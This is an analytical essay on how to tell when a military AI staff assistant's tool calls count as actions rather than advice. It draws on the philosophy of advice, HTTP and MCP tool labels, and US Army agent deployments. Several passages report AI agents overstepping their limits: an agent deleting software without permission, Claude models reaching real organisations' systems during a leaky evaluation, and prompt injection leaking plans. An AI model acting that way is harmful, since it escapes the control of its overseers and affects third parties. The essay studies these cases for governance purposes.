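# When an AI Assistant's Output Counts as an Action Rather Than Advice

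## What a staff assistant produces and why the label matters

A staff assistant is an AI system that does the work of a military staff: gathering information, planning, drafting and passing on messages. Much of its output is text for an officer to read. The rest is instructions to other software, which may then save a file, search a database, move a camera or transmit a message. Officials tend to describe such systems as sources of advice or "options" and to promise that people stay in charge of decisions. That promise depends on distinguishing advice from action, which is hard when one request from an officer can produce a paragraph of analysis, a saved file and a sent message within a few seconds.

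An output could count as an action because it takes effect outside the assistant, affects third parties (people who are neither the user nor the person who set the task), is irreversible, goes unchecked before someone acts on it, or is itself an order. Choosing among these five criteria requires some knowledge of how these systems work and how a headquarters uses documents.

### From text to tool call

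A staff assistant is built around a large language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce more text. If an officer asks the model to warn a neighbouring unit about a blocked bridge, it can write the warning, but a person has to send it.

Developers turn the model into a tool user by surrounding it with ordinary software, which engineers often call a harness. The harness gives the model the officer's request and a list of available tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the details the tool needs, such as a recipient, subject line and body for a message tool. Developers train the model to make a tool call when a tool would help. A tool call is a structured request that names the tool and fills in those details. When the harness finds one in the model's output, it runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's input as text.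 The model then either makes another call or answers the officer.

Suppose an officer asks whether a fuel convoy can reach a river crossing by dawn. The model writes a call to look up the convoy's last reported position, and the harness runs it and returns a grid reference. A second call, to a route planner, returns a driving time of five hours, and a third, to a road-status database, returns a closure. The model then writes that the convoy will not arrive before eight. The officer reads only that sentence, but three tool calls ran to produce it.

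Execution is the moment when software carries out a tool call. Until then, the call is only text. The harness can refuse it because the assistant lacks permission, hold it until an officer presses a button, or run it at once, and the people who build and configure the system decide which. A call's consequences are hard to judge from its wording. A call to save a file in one officer's folder differs in only one field from a call to save it in a whole division's folder, and access rights that an administrator set months earlier determine who can open the file.

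The US Army has working versions of this arrangement. Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, describes two linked tools at Army Cyber Command, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, that let soldiers query a very large store of network data in ordinary language. The software identifies a threat, and the soldier then assesses it and decides how to respond. People usually call a tool-using system an "agent", though they apply the word loosely. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which answer questions, with agents, which can act on a user's instructions, for instance by replying to emails or updating software.

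### Staff work and release

A commander cannot read every report or work out every timetable, so a staff does this work. Its officers specialise in fields such as intelligence, operations, supply and communications. They collect information, compare possible plans, write the orders that put the chosen plan into effect, and coordinate with other headquarters.

In an essay for War on the Rocks, a former action officer, an official who carries staff work from office to office, divides the typical job into five stages. A requirement arrives, someone assigns it to an office, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a deliverable (usually a paper, a course of action or a decision brief), and someone follows up until the work is complete. The essay is about Washington agencies, but the sequence also fits headquarters in the field reasonably well. The former officer expects software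 to assign tasks better than people do, but considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate because officers who hand over their thinking end up unable to explain how they reached a conclusion.

The staff of a field headquarters often produces orders. An operations officer turns the commander's chosen course of action into a draft that sets out the situation, the mission, which unit does what and when, and how supply and communications will work. Other sections correct the parts that concern them. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the text. An authorised person then releases it, which turns the draft into an official message or order, and the headquarters transmits it to the units below.

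The last draft and the released order may have the same wording, but recipients have to obey only the released order, because their duty rests on the sender's authority rather than on the text. Headquarters also commonly share drafts with subordinate staffs before release so that they can begin planning, which means many people can read a draft before any of them has to follow it.

### What the US military had in use in 2026

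The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, which gives personnel at the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) access to commercial AI models. The department introduced it in December 2025. In September 2026, a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The official also announced plans to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. The day after Harper's report, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher official count, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million.

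Users of the platform can also build agents with Agent Designer, a Google tool, by describing what they want in plain language. They built over 103,000 in less than five weeks, an official told Breaking Defense, and by mid-April 2026 had run more than 1.1 million sessions, a session being one use of one agent by one person. The official put the average at about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. Since popular agents can account for thousands of sessions each, many of the others must have sat idle. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents in a late June notice (CDAO, 2026). Google claims more than half a million on a Defense One page it sponsored, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*.

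These counts do not show how many agents can do more than write. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised that users could build agents that perform multi-step tasks and draw on various data sources, and could share those agents with their teams. But some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates (assessments of what an operation would require), and the department expects a person to review each draft before submitting it. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes the agents as "narrow, task-specific assistants".

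Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on 25 June 2026, is closer to a commander's staff. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". They said the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk reported that the agents would recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that staffs now coordinate by hand, beginning with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but its announcement included no results from either.

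Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, has gone further in giving agents jobs. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents for particular roles. The command's leader, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that by August it had 17 "agentic mission elements" and was using agents to search the department's network every day. The task force also helps with routine work such as writing situation reports. Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record and carries out its mission "with a human watching".

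On 12 October he said that all of this work still had a human in the loop, MeriTalk reported. At the same event Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described the next step, Project Griffin. Its first contracts would pay for agents that respond to intruders instead of only detecting them, within limits set by a human operator. The Army also wants offensive cyber agents that work with "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), though no working tool is publicly known.

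It is much less clear how well these systems perform than how many people use them. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports Eubank saying that an agent finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, whose team builds agents alongside soldiers, told a conference in November that one agent had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 and another had cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, MeriTalk reported. All of these figures measure speed, not how often the work was wrong, and they come from the people who built or command the agents. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that it was still unclear how good the department's AI output was in general. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* includes Eubank's assurance that no agent has "strayed", but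 this also rests on his word, and it describes agents that trained in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and that the command keeps within tight limits. The public evidence supports the claim that many people use these systems to draft and search, but it does not establish how reliably an assistant could send messages or change shared records by itself.

### What depends on the label

Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, warned in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) of a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". All three safeguards depend on what a headquarters counts as an action.

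Ceder reported that a governance board at Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised and which are still, in Eubank's words, something "a human should check". A rule that an officer must approve every action works only if people agree on what counts as an action. On a broad reading, the officer has to approve each database search and loses the time the assistant saved. A narrow reading could let the assistant move cameras and edit maps without approval. The Army is also considering a "risk continuum" policy, under which the degree of human involvement might vary with the situation, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Such a policy would still need to specify what the human is involved in.

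Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent, reportedly chose to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. It didn't need anyone's permission to do so, and the result was a 13-hour outage.

The department's assurance about Agent Network covers selecting and striking targets, but it doesn't address whether an agent may, unprompted, redirect a sensor that looks for targets or change how a vehicle appears on the commander's map.

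Actions need more detailed logs than advice does. When an officer takes advice, a copy of the conversation may be enough, since the officer's decision leaves its own record. If the assistant has altered a map or sent a message, an investigator will want the exact tool call, the time it ran, the account used, and the state of the map beforehand. Keeping such records for hundreds of thousands of agents is a lot of work. One defence intelligence security official, who works outside the Agent Network programme, told Defense One that merely tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

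Advice leaves responsibility for the decision with the person advised. When the assistant's output counts as an action, responsibility could lie with the person who set the task, the administrator who granted the access, the officer, if any, who approved the action, or the commander who put the system into use. The former action officer in War on the Rocks insists that people keep ownership of tasks, so that a chain of accountability runs from action officers up to executives. Eubank likewise says that "humans are all responsible for risk", but neither settles which human is responsible for a given action.

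### Eight outputs

In each of the following cases, an operations officer in a brigade headquarters is using a staff assistant to plan a withdrawal across a river. Every case except the recommendation involves a tool call, which the harness executes as soon as the model writes it, without an officer's approval.

1. A recommended course of action. In reply to the officer's question, the assistant writes that the brigade should withdraw over the northern bridge rather than the southern one, and gives its reasons. The text appears on her screen.
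2. A draft order in an officer's private folder. The assistant writes an order for the withdrawal, marks it "draft" and saves it where only she can open it.
3. The same draft in a folder that subordinate headquarters read. The text and the marking are identical. The staffs of the brigade's battalions open this folder routinely.
4. A query to an outside database. To learn how much weight the northern bridge can bear, the assistant searches a database that a civilian engineering agency runs. The query names the bridge.
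5. A message to a neighbouring unit. The assistant informs the brigade next door which roads the withdrawing battalions expect to use, and at what hours.
6. A request that turns a surveillance camera to a new area. The camera has been covering the southern bridge. The assistant asks its control software to point it at the northern one, and it cannot cover both.
7. A contact relabelled "hostile" on the shared map. A contact is an object that sensors have detected, in this case a vehicle near the northern bridge. The assistant changes its label from "unknown" to "hostile", and the new label appears on the screen of every unit that has the map open.
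8. An order sent in the commander's name. The assistant transmits the withdrawal order to the battalions over the official channel, with the brigade commander's name at the foot.

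## What advice is and how an adviser stops advising

The recommendation to use the northern bridge is the clearest example of advice among the eight outputs, but not because of its wording. The assistant might write "Withdraw over the northern bridge", and a brigade commander could use the same words to give an order.

### Hobbes on command and counsel

In *Of Counsell*, chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) noticed that people who command and people who give counsel both say "Doe this". He thought listeners can usually tell the two apart once they know who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. In his account, someone who commands expects the hearer to act simply because the speaker wills it, and claims a benefit for himself. A counsellor gives reasons and claims only to benefit the hearer. A command can oblige the hearer, for instance if he has promised to obey, but counsel cannot.

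The difference in reasons applies well when an officer reads the assistant's recommendation. The recommendation is based on facts about the bridge and the roads, so if she learns that engineers closed the northern bridge an hour ago, she no longer has reason to follow it. If the commander had ordered a withdrawal over that bridge, she would have to report the closure and ask him to change the order. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, makes the same contrast with a parent who tells a teenager to be home by half past ten and advises him not to drink more than two beers. If the parent loses an argument about the beer, the parent has to withdraw the advice, but the curfew stands until the parent decides to lift it.

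Some officers will skip the reasons and accept the recommendation because the assistant is usually right. They are still taking advice, because they treat the source as evidence that the northern bridge is better, and news of the closure would still change their minds. Obedience, as Owens describes it in *What is the problem with authority*, is complying because of an obligation that comes from a command's source, whatever the command's other merits.

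Hobbes's distinction based on who benefits works less well. An order to withdraw may benefit the battalion that receives it more than anyone else, and *How to Guide with Words* (Kim, 2025) mentions a parent who orders a child to take medicine. The assistant's recommendation serves the whole brigade rather than the officer who asked, and a program has no obvious good of its own. A blog post, *Thomas Hobbes on Counsel vs. Command* (2025), points out that Hobbes himself counts the Ten Commandments as commands, though it is hard to see how disobedience would harm God. The post also quotes his earlier *De Cive*, where the reason for following advice comes from the matter itself, while the reason for following a command is the will of the person giving it. That version is easier to use in a headquarters because nobody has to work out who benefits.

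The officer can ignore the recommendation without disobeying anyone, so the difference in obligation holds too. Hobbes's explanation of this difference does not fit the military. He said that a person who rejects counsel hurts only himself, but an officer who picks the wrong bridge hurts several battalions. His exception, that someone who promises to follow counsel turns it into a command, is more useful. If the brigade commander instructs his staff to adopt whatever route the assistant recommends, the officer has to follow the recommendation, even though the text on the screen is the same. A developer who studied only the assistant's outputs would miss the change.

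### Advising as a directive or an assertion

Later philosophers have mostly tried to fit advising into J. L. Austin's and John Searle's classifications of speech acts, the things people do in saying something.

On the directive account, an adviser tries to get the hearer to do something, and her authority rests on knowing what is good for him. "Water your seedlings after you plant them!" fits this account well. According to Kim, the philosopher Eric Wiland holds a demanding version, in which an adviser must intend to direct the hearer. In Wiland's view, someone who says "If I were you, I would do it, but do what you want" has not fully advised. Kim also treats advice as a directive, but in a less demanding sense. The adviser guides the hearer's thinking for the hearer's own sake and does not demand compliance.

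On the assertive account, an adviser tells the hearer something that bears on his decision, such as "Watering your seedlings helps them to root." The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held a view of this kind, thought that "I advise you to apply to Balliol" amounts to "Balliol is your best choice". The adviser wants the hearer to believe this but need not intend to influence what he does.

Staff recommendations usually contain both directives and assertions. "Withdraw over the northern bridge" fits the directive account of advice, and "The southern bridge will not carry the heaviest vehicles" fits the assertive one. Habgood-Coote argues that this mixture is normal and that both accounts are therefore wrong. People say both "Laura advised Robin to take up running" and "Ruth advised Mark that there were frogs on the cycle path." If Robin never runs, that is mainly Robin's fault, but if there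 are no frogs, what Ruth said was wrong.

Habgood-Coote adds a case in which the adviser neither recommends nor asserts anything. Fred is thinking of leaving his home town, but his partner is committed to staying. His friend Alex asks him about the relationship, ways to manage long distance, and what his partner thinks. Habgood-Coote counts this as advising because Alex has helped Fred make up his mind. He concedes that "Alex advised me, but she didn't give any advice" sounds odd, and this is his least secure example. His argument against the two accounts doesn't need it, since Laura and Ruth already fall on different sides.

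Defenders of the older accounts could reply that "advise" has two meanings. If so, using the word once for both should sound strange. Habgood-Coote points out that it doesn't, as in "Jane advised Harry to take a taxi and that he would be late." Defenders could also reply that advice phrased as a statement always makes a recommendation indirectly, so that Ruth's remark about frogs also recommends another route. Habgood-Coote answers that a financial adviser can state facts about investments without hinting where to put the money. The same linguistic evidence would also support the opposite theory, that Laura's recommendation indirectly asserts that running would be good for Robin. He concludes that advising is an activity people carry out through several kinds of speech act. If he is right, nobody can identify advice by checking whether an output is phrased as an instruction, a statement or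 a question.

### Advising as collaborative deliberation

Habgood-Coote calls this activity collaborative deliberation. On his definition, one person advises another when all of the following are true:

- They think together about a practical problem, with the aim of resolving it. A friend who offers solutions to someone who only wants to complain about a colleague has misread the conversation.
- The problem is the advisee's responsibility.
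- Both treat the problem, while they discuss it, as if it were a shared concern. He calls this a pretence, because the advisee is really deciding what to do and the adviser is not.
- The pretence leaves the problem as it was. If a man asks how he should break up with his partner, the question does not become how he and his adviser should do it.
- The reasons that bear on the problem also stay the same. An adviser can point out reasons or try to persuade the advisee to see things differently, but she cannot create a reason just by telling him to act, as someone giving an order can.
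- The advisee remains responsible for resolving the problem. He still has to decide whether to follow the advice, and the adviser takes on no commitment about what he will do.

The definition is about people, but a headquarters can check its conditions about the problem, the reasons and the responsibility without a theory of machine thought, because they concern the officer's position. A strict reader could still say that a language model neither thinks with anyone nor pretends anything, so a staff assistant never advises, but then the word would be useless for sorting the eight outputs. Kim's account is harder to apply here because, under it, the type of speech act depends mainly on what the speaker intends.

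### When an adviser takes over

In Habgood-Coote's main example of an adviser who goes too far, Tariq asks Hannah for the best way to train for a marathon. She draws up a training and nutrition plan, and he decides to follow it. Up to this point she has advised him. Then, to his surprise, she starts phoning early in the morning to make sure he gets up for training, dropping off meals at his house and booking sessions with the physio. This may help him, but Hannah has taken on obligations that belong to a joint decision they never made. Habgood-Coote says she has moved from advising into joint planning and that Tariq could tell her to "buzz off".

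A staff assistant can do the same in a few seconds. Suppose the officer accepts the northern bridge, and the assistant at once turns the camera towards it and tells the neighbouring brigade which roads the battalions will use. Both steps follow sensibly from her choice, but they also settle questions she may not have considered, such as whether to leave the southern bridge unwatched and how much to tell the neighbours.

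Kim would describe Hannah's mistake slightly differently. Kim adopts a rule from the philosopher Marina Sbisà that an adviser must neither hinder the advisee from following the advice nor pre-empt him. Advice that breaks this rule is defective but still advice. The two descriptions are compatible if we judge each output separately. The assistant's recommendation was advice when the officer read it, but turning the camera afterwards was not.

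If Tariq had asked Hannah to book the physio, she would not have been advising him when she called the clinic, but she would have been carrying out his decision rather than making it for him. The same is true when an officer tells the assistant to send a particular message. An output can therefore stop being advice without the assistant overstepping.

David Gauthier says in *Practical Reasoning* (1963), in a passage Habgood-Coote quotes, that the problem and the decision belong to the advisee, and that a speaker who seeks to make the decision and impose it is no longer advising. An assistant that works out which bridge is best and reports the answer has reached a conclusion, but it has imposed nothing on the officer. When the harness executes a call to turn the camera as soon as the model writes it, the model makes the choice and imposes it in the same step.

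An adviser can impose a decision with words alone. Habgood-Coote imagines two friends who have dinner every week and take turns choosing the restaurant. The one whose turn it is phones the other for help choosing between Thali and Root. If the other friend talks through their tastes and dietary restrictions and then leaves the choice to the caller, he is advising. If he gets bored and announces a decision by saying "Let's go to Root!", he has gone beyond advising, although nobody has booked a table yet.

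In all these cases, the person advised still has a decision to make. Applying this condition requires specifying which decision. Turning the camera determines where it points but leaves open which bridge the brigade will use. Saving a draft order in the officer's private folder only creates a file, and she still has to decide whether to seek the order's release. Each of the five criteria tests for a different sign that someone has lost the chance to decide, such as an effect that nobody can reverse or an order that the recipient must obey.

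### One option and thirty seconds

Suppose the assistant recommends the northern bridge, mentions no other route and gives the officer thirty seconds to answer. Under Sbisà's rules, as Kim reports them, this would not be advice if the officer really had no choice, because the person advised must be able to choose among several courses of action. Kim objects that people can always decline to do what someone advises, so the rule excludes almost nothing. Advice can also point to the only acceptable course, as when a man who has lied to his wife about his salary asks a friend what to do and the friend advises him to tell her the truth. Kim treats helping someone choose among alternatives as one way for advice to be good, but does not think advice needs alternatives to count as advice.

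This seems right about recommending a single option. If a flood has washed away the southern bridge, an assistant that recommends only the northern one has left out no usable crossing, and the officer can still keep the brigade where it is. If both bridges are standing, the recommendation is worse because it omits a usable crossing, but the officer still makes the choice.

The time limit is harder to assess. Haste alone does not turn advice into something else, since Kim allows that someone may follow advice without deliberating because there is no time. What happens when the thirty seconds run out matters more. If nothing happens, the officer has received rushed advice, and the brigade does not move without her. If the assistant sends the order unless she objects, she can only stop a decision already under way, and the order could go out without her deciding anything if she spent those thirty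 seconds on the telephone.

The source of the time limit also matters. An approaching enemy column may leave only thirty seconds, and then the hurry is part of her problem. But if an administrator chose the limit for convenience, the software has replaced the question of how to get the brigade across the river with the narrower question of whether to accept the northern bridge now. This breaks Habgood-Coote's condition that advising leave the problem unchanged. The Department of War's promise of options "within seconds" describes how quickly its agents produce them and doesn't specify how long a commander has to choose.

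Hobbes would have found fault with the rushed recommendation even if no action followed automatically, because thirty seconds leaves little time for what he wanted from counsel. He thought a counsellor's job was to make the consequences of an action plain, and he preferred to hear counsellors one at a time because the listener could then interrupt and object.

### The objection that all advice steers

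One could object that there is no real line between advising and deciding, because every adviser influences the decision by choosing which facts to mention and which option to put first. Kim notes that designers influence people through the way they present choices, as with unpleasant pictures on cigarette packets or organ-donation schemes that include everyone who does not opt out. People also tend to accept recommendations from machines. If the officer approves whatever appears at the top of the screen, her approval looks like a formality.

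Kim replies that advice guides people by offering them reasons to weigh, accept or reject. Advisers often withdraw their advice when someone challenges it, and they would be less willing to do so if they mainly wanted to get their way. This describes good advisers better than bad ones, and it offers little reassurance about software that may steer people without anyone intending it.

A stronger reply does not depend on the adviser's motives. An officer whom the assistant has steered towards the northern bridge can still ask about the southern one, ring an engineer or wait, and the brigade stays put meanwhile. If the assistant sends the order itself, she can do these things only after the order has gone out. The remedies also differ. A headquarters can deal with one-sided recommendations by requiring the assistant to show alternatives, but withholding its permission to make tool calls would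 leave them just as one-sided.

Hobbes also thought that pressure alone does not turn counsel into command. He used "exhortation" for counsel that is "vehemently pressed". He regarded people who exhort when asked for counsel as corrupt counsellors, because they work on the listener's passions instead of reasoning from consequences, but he still called them counsellors. Exhortation becomes command when the speaker has authority to command, as the leader of an army does, however gently he phrases it.

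The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Kim cites, pointed out that even an order leaves the recipient free to decide whether to obey. A battalion commander who receives the withdrawal order can refuse to carry it out, but the order is still not advice. Advice must leave the recipient free to go either way without disobeying anyone, as a recommendation leaves the officer who reads it. The battalion commander, by contrast, has acquired what Raz, in a line that Owens quotes, calls a duty he "did not have before". An assistant can therefore take a decision away from someone by carrying it out, as it does when it turns the camera, or by passing on an order that obliges the recipient to decide one way.

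## Whether the output takes effect outside the assistant

Under the boundary criterion, an output is an action if executing it changes the state of something outside the assistant. Turning the camera meets this criterion, and when the assistant does it by itself, the change happens before the officer has chosen.

"State" here means whatever persists after the call has finished, such as the contents of a folder or the direction of a camera. A call is an action only if it leaves the state different from what it would have been had the harness refused the call. If the assistant asks for the camera to point at the northern bridge and it already points there, the call changes nothing and is not an action. A call that the harness is holding for approval is not an action either, even if its wording is alarming. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the output reads like a suggestion or a command,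 so an engineer can apply it without a theory of speech acts.

### Where the assistant ends

The definition doesn't specify what counts as outside. A headquarters could draw the boundary around the model alone, the model and its harness, the officer's computer, or the headquarters' whole network. Each choice changes which of the two copies of the draft order count as outside.

| Boundary drawn around | Draft in the private folder | Same draft in the shared folder |
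|---|---|---|
| The model | Action | Action |
| The model and harness | Action | Action |
| The officer's computer | Not an action if the folder is on its disk | Action if the folder is on a server |
| The headquarters network | Not an action | Not an action if the folder is on the brigade's own server |

A boundary drawn around the model alone can't separate actions from advice. Even showing a sentence on the officer's screen changes software outside the model, so every output that reached anyone would count as an action.

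Including the harness fits ordinary usage better, since officers think of the model and harness together as "the assistant". The boundary then contains the conversation and the assistant's working notes but not the officer's folder, so saving a draft in that folder is an action even though nobody else can open it. If the boundary is her computer, whether saving the draft counts as an action depends on whether the folder is on the computer's disk or on a central server, which she may not know.

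Using the network boundary gives the strangest result. The battalion staffs can open the shared draft and start planning from it, but saving it would not count as an action because the file never leaves the brigade's server. If an administrator later set the server to copy the folder to each battalion, the same save would count. The classification would depend on how the files are stored, when the important difference between the two drafts is who can read them.

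A headquarters could instead draw the boundary by access, around whatever only the officer and her assistant can read or change. The private draft would then be inside and the shared draft outside, which matches how people treat their own unfinished work. But if the assistant deleted the officer's only copy of her notes, the deletion would not count as an action because the notes were inside the boundary, though she would surely consider it one.

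The safest default is to draw the boundary around the model and harness. That deletion then counts as an action, and so does every harmless save, but a headquarters can name saves to private folders as exempt from approval. It is harder to start from a narrower definition and write a rule that covers damage nobody thought of as an action.

### How software already separates reading from changing

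Web developers use a similar distinction. Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, a set of rules in which each request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, PUT to replace one or DELETE to remove one. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022) sets out the current rules.

The HTTP standard calls a method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change", as quoted in notes from a developers' meetup, *#19.1 HTTP method 共同研究會* (2022). GET is safe, but PUT and DELETE are not. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, browsers can call safe methods without risking harm to the server, which lets them fetch pages before anyone asks for them.

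A safe request can still change the server. It may write a log entry or update its statistics, and a badly built site could delete a record whenever someone opens a certain page. Under the web standard, the request is still safe because the client didn't ask for the change. The boundary criterion is stricter because it depends on the result, so an assistant that opened the page that deletes a record would have taken an action, even though its request was safe.

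When a request method is meant to change something, the sender may not know how much will change. Fielding points out that the exact effect of a PUT request is known only at the receiving server. Replacing the "current version" of an article, for instance, might also create a separate numbered version and add links between the two. A harness that interprets a request correctly can therefore still miss some of its effects.

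The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools, makes finer distinctions. When the project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client, which is part of the harness, calls them. The server's developer can attach four labels to each tool. The schema for the July version defines these labels as follows and gives the value a client should assume when one is missing.

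| Label | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes as well as additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same details has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

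The labels for destructive and repeatable tools matter only for tools that are not read-only. The Model Context Protocol project has since listed only minor changes to the specification, and none of them alter these labels.

If a developer doesn't label a tool, a client should assume by default that it changes things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. This suits a headquarters, where a forgotten label should lead to an unnecessary question rather than an unexpected message. In practice the protection is uneven. The maintainers acknowledged in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog that many servers have no labels and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

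The labels don't guarantee anything either, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. While the labels were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, and another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling all the labels hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for guarantees.

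A headquarters that runs its own servers has better reason to trust their labels, but two problems remain even if every developer is honest. "External" may mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond the organisation's network, depending on where the server runs, so the label doesn't settle where the boundary lies. The labels also apply to a tool as a whole, so a file-saving tool has the same labels whether the assistant uses it on the officer's private folder or on the folder the battalions read. A working group of MCP developers is considering whether clients should evaluate some labels when a tool is called. For now, a harness that needs to tell the two drafts apart has to check the folder name itself.

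### A query that reveals a plan

The assistant's query about the northern bridge doesn't change the engineering agency's figures, so on a plain reading of the criterion, the assistant has not acted. But the agency, and anyone who can read its records, can now learn that someone in a brigade headquarters wants to know how much weight the bridge can bear. An enemy with access to those records could guess the route of the withdrawal.

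A defender of the criterion could correctly point out that the query did change something, because the agency's server added a line to its log, and that line is what the enemy would want to read. But if log entries count, almost every request to another machine is an action, including a routine check of the weather forecast. MDN's definition can disregard log entries because the client doesn't request them, whereas the boundary criterion depends only on results and has no such exception. Most log entries are trivial and a few give away a plan, but both kinds change the server by the same amount.

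How much a query exposes depends on details that the officer never sees. A GET request carries its search terms in the web address, and InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) mentions leaks into access logs among the drawbacks. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new safe method that puts the query in the body of the request instead. This would keep the bridge's name out of a log that records only addresses, though the agency would still have to read the query to answer it. Fielding warns that the request field telling a server where the user found a link can reveal the address of a confidential internal page. An MCP server can also specify details of a tool call to be copied into headers that machines along the route can read, and the specification advises developers never to do this with sensitive details.

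A harness can at least notice such a query from MCP's labels, because a tool can be labeled both read-only and open to the outside world. The specification also recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent accidental or malicious leaks. An officer who saw the bridge's name in the query could ask for the figures on twenty bridges instead. However, clients are not required to follow this recommendation, and one that skips confirmation for every read-only tool would never show her the query.

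Combining tools makes this worse. The MCP maintainers cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, so an attacker could trick an assistant that reads the withdrawal plan into sending part of it out. The assistant can leak data just by typing it into a search box, because whoever runs the database receives the query. The maintainers conclude that no label on a single tool can show how risky it is, because the risk depends on which other tools the assistant has in the same session.

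A separate rule about which information may leave the headquarters is simpler than repairing the criterion by treating what outsiders know as part of the world's state. That repair would make the query an action, because the agency has learned something, but it would also make the recommendation on the officer's screen an action, because she has learned something too.

### Text that takes effect through its reader

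AI safety researchers have long disputed whether answering a question is a way of acting on the world. Some hoped to make a very capable AI safe by letting it do nothing but answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this proposal in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They defined an "Oracle AI" as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, which already treats an answer as a kind of act. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, in part because it could manipulate the people who read its answers. For example, a system with no tools can get a bridge closed by persuading an engineer to close it.

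Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a related idea the same year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. In his account, a "tool" AI and an "agent" AI both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool presents its calculation to the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route that the driver is free to ignore. This distinction is close to the boundary criterion. Under it, the assistant behaves as a tool when it recommends the northern bridge and as an agent when it turns the camera.

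Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the distinction would not last. He argued that a tool has to wait for a person at every step, so an agent that does the same work will be faster and cheaper, which gives its owners good reason to let it act. He also argued that systems learn better when they can choose their own data and experiments. The US Army's interest in cyber agents that need little human oversight fits his prediction. But he was predicting which systems people will build, which is no reason to think that making a recommendation and turning a camera are the same kind of output.

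The argument about oracles is the more serious objection. It shows that answers can have enormous effects, which a headquarters would miss if it worried only about tool calls. But if every effect through a reader counted, a weather forecast would be an action and no output would be advice. The criterion can avoid this by counting only the changes that happen before a person makes a choice. The recommendation changes the officer's screen, which is part of the assistant's own interface, and the brigade moves only if she and her commander decide that it should. This rule is harder to defend when officers approve recommendations without checking them, but that is a fault in the checking, which the boundary criterion cannot detect.

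The rule also depends on the reader being a person. If another program in the headquarters scans the assistant's written answers for grid references and plots them on the shared map, the assistant's text changes the map without a tool call or anyone's decision. Staff need to know which programs read the assistant's plain text before they treat it as harmless.

### Connections that nobody intended

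Each case so far has assumed that the headquarters knows what its assistant can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had been wrong about this in some of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during exercises meant to measure their hacking skills.

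According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models searched for their fictional targets, came across real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

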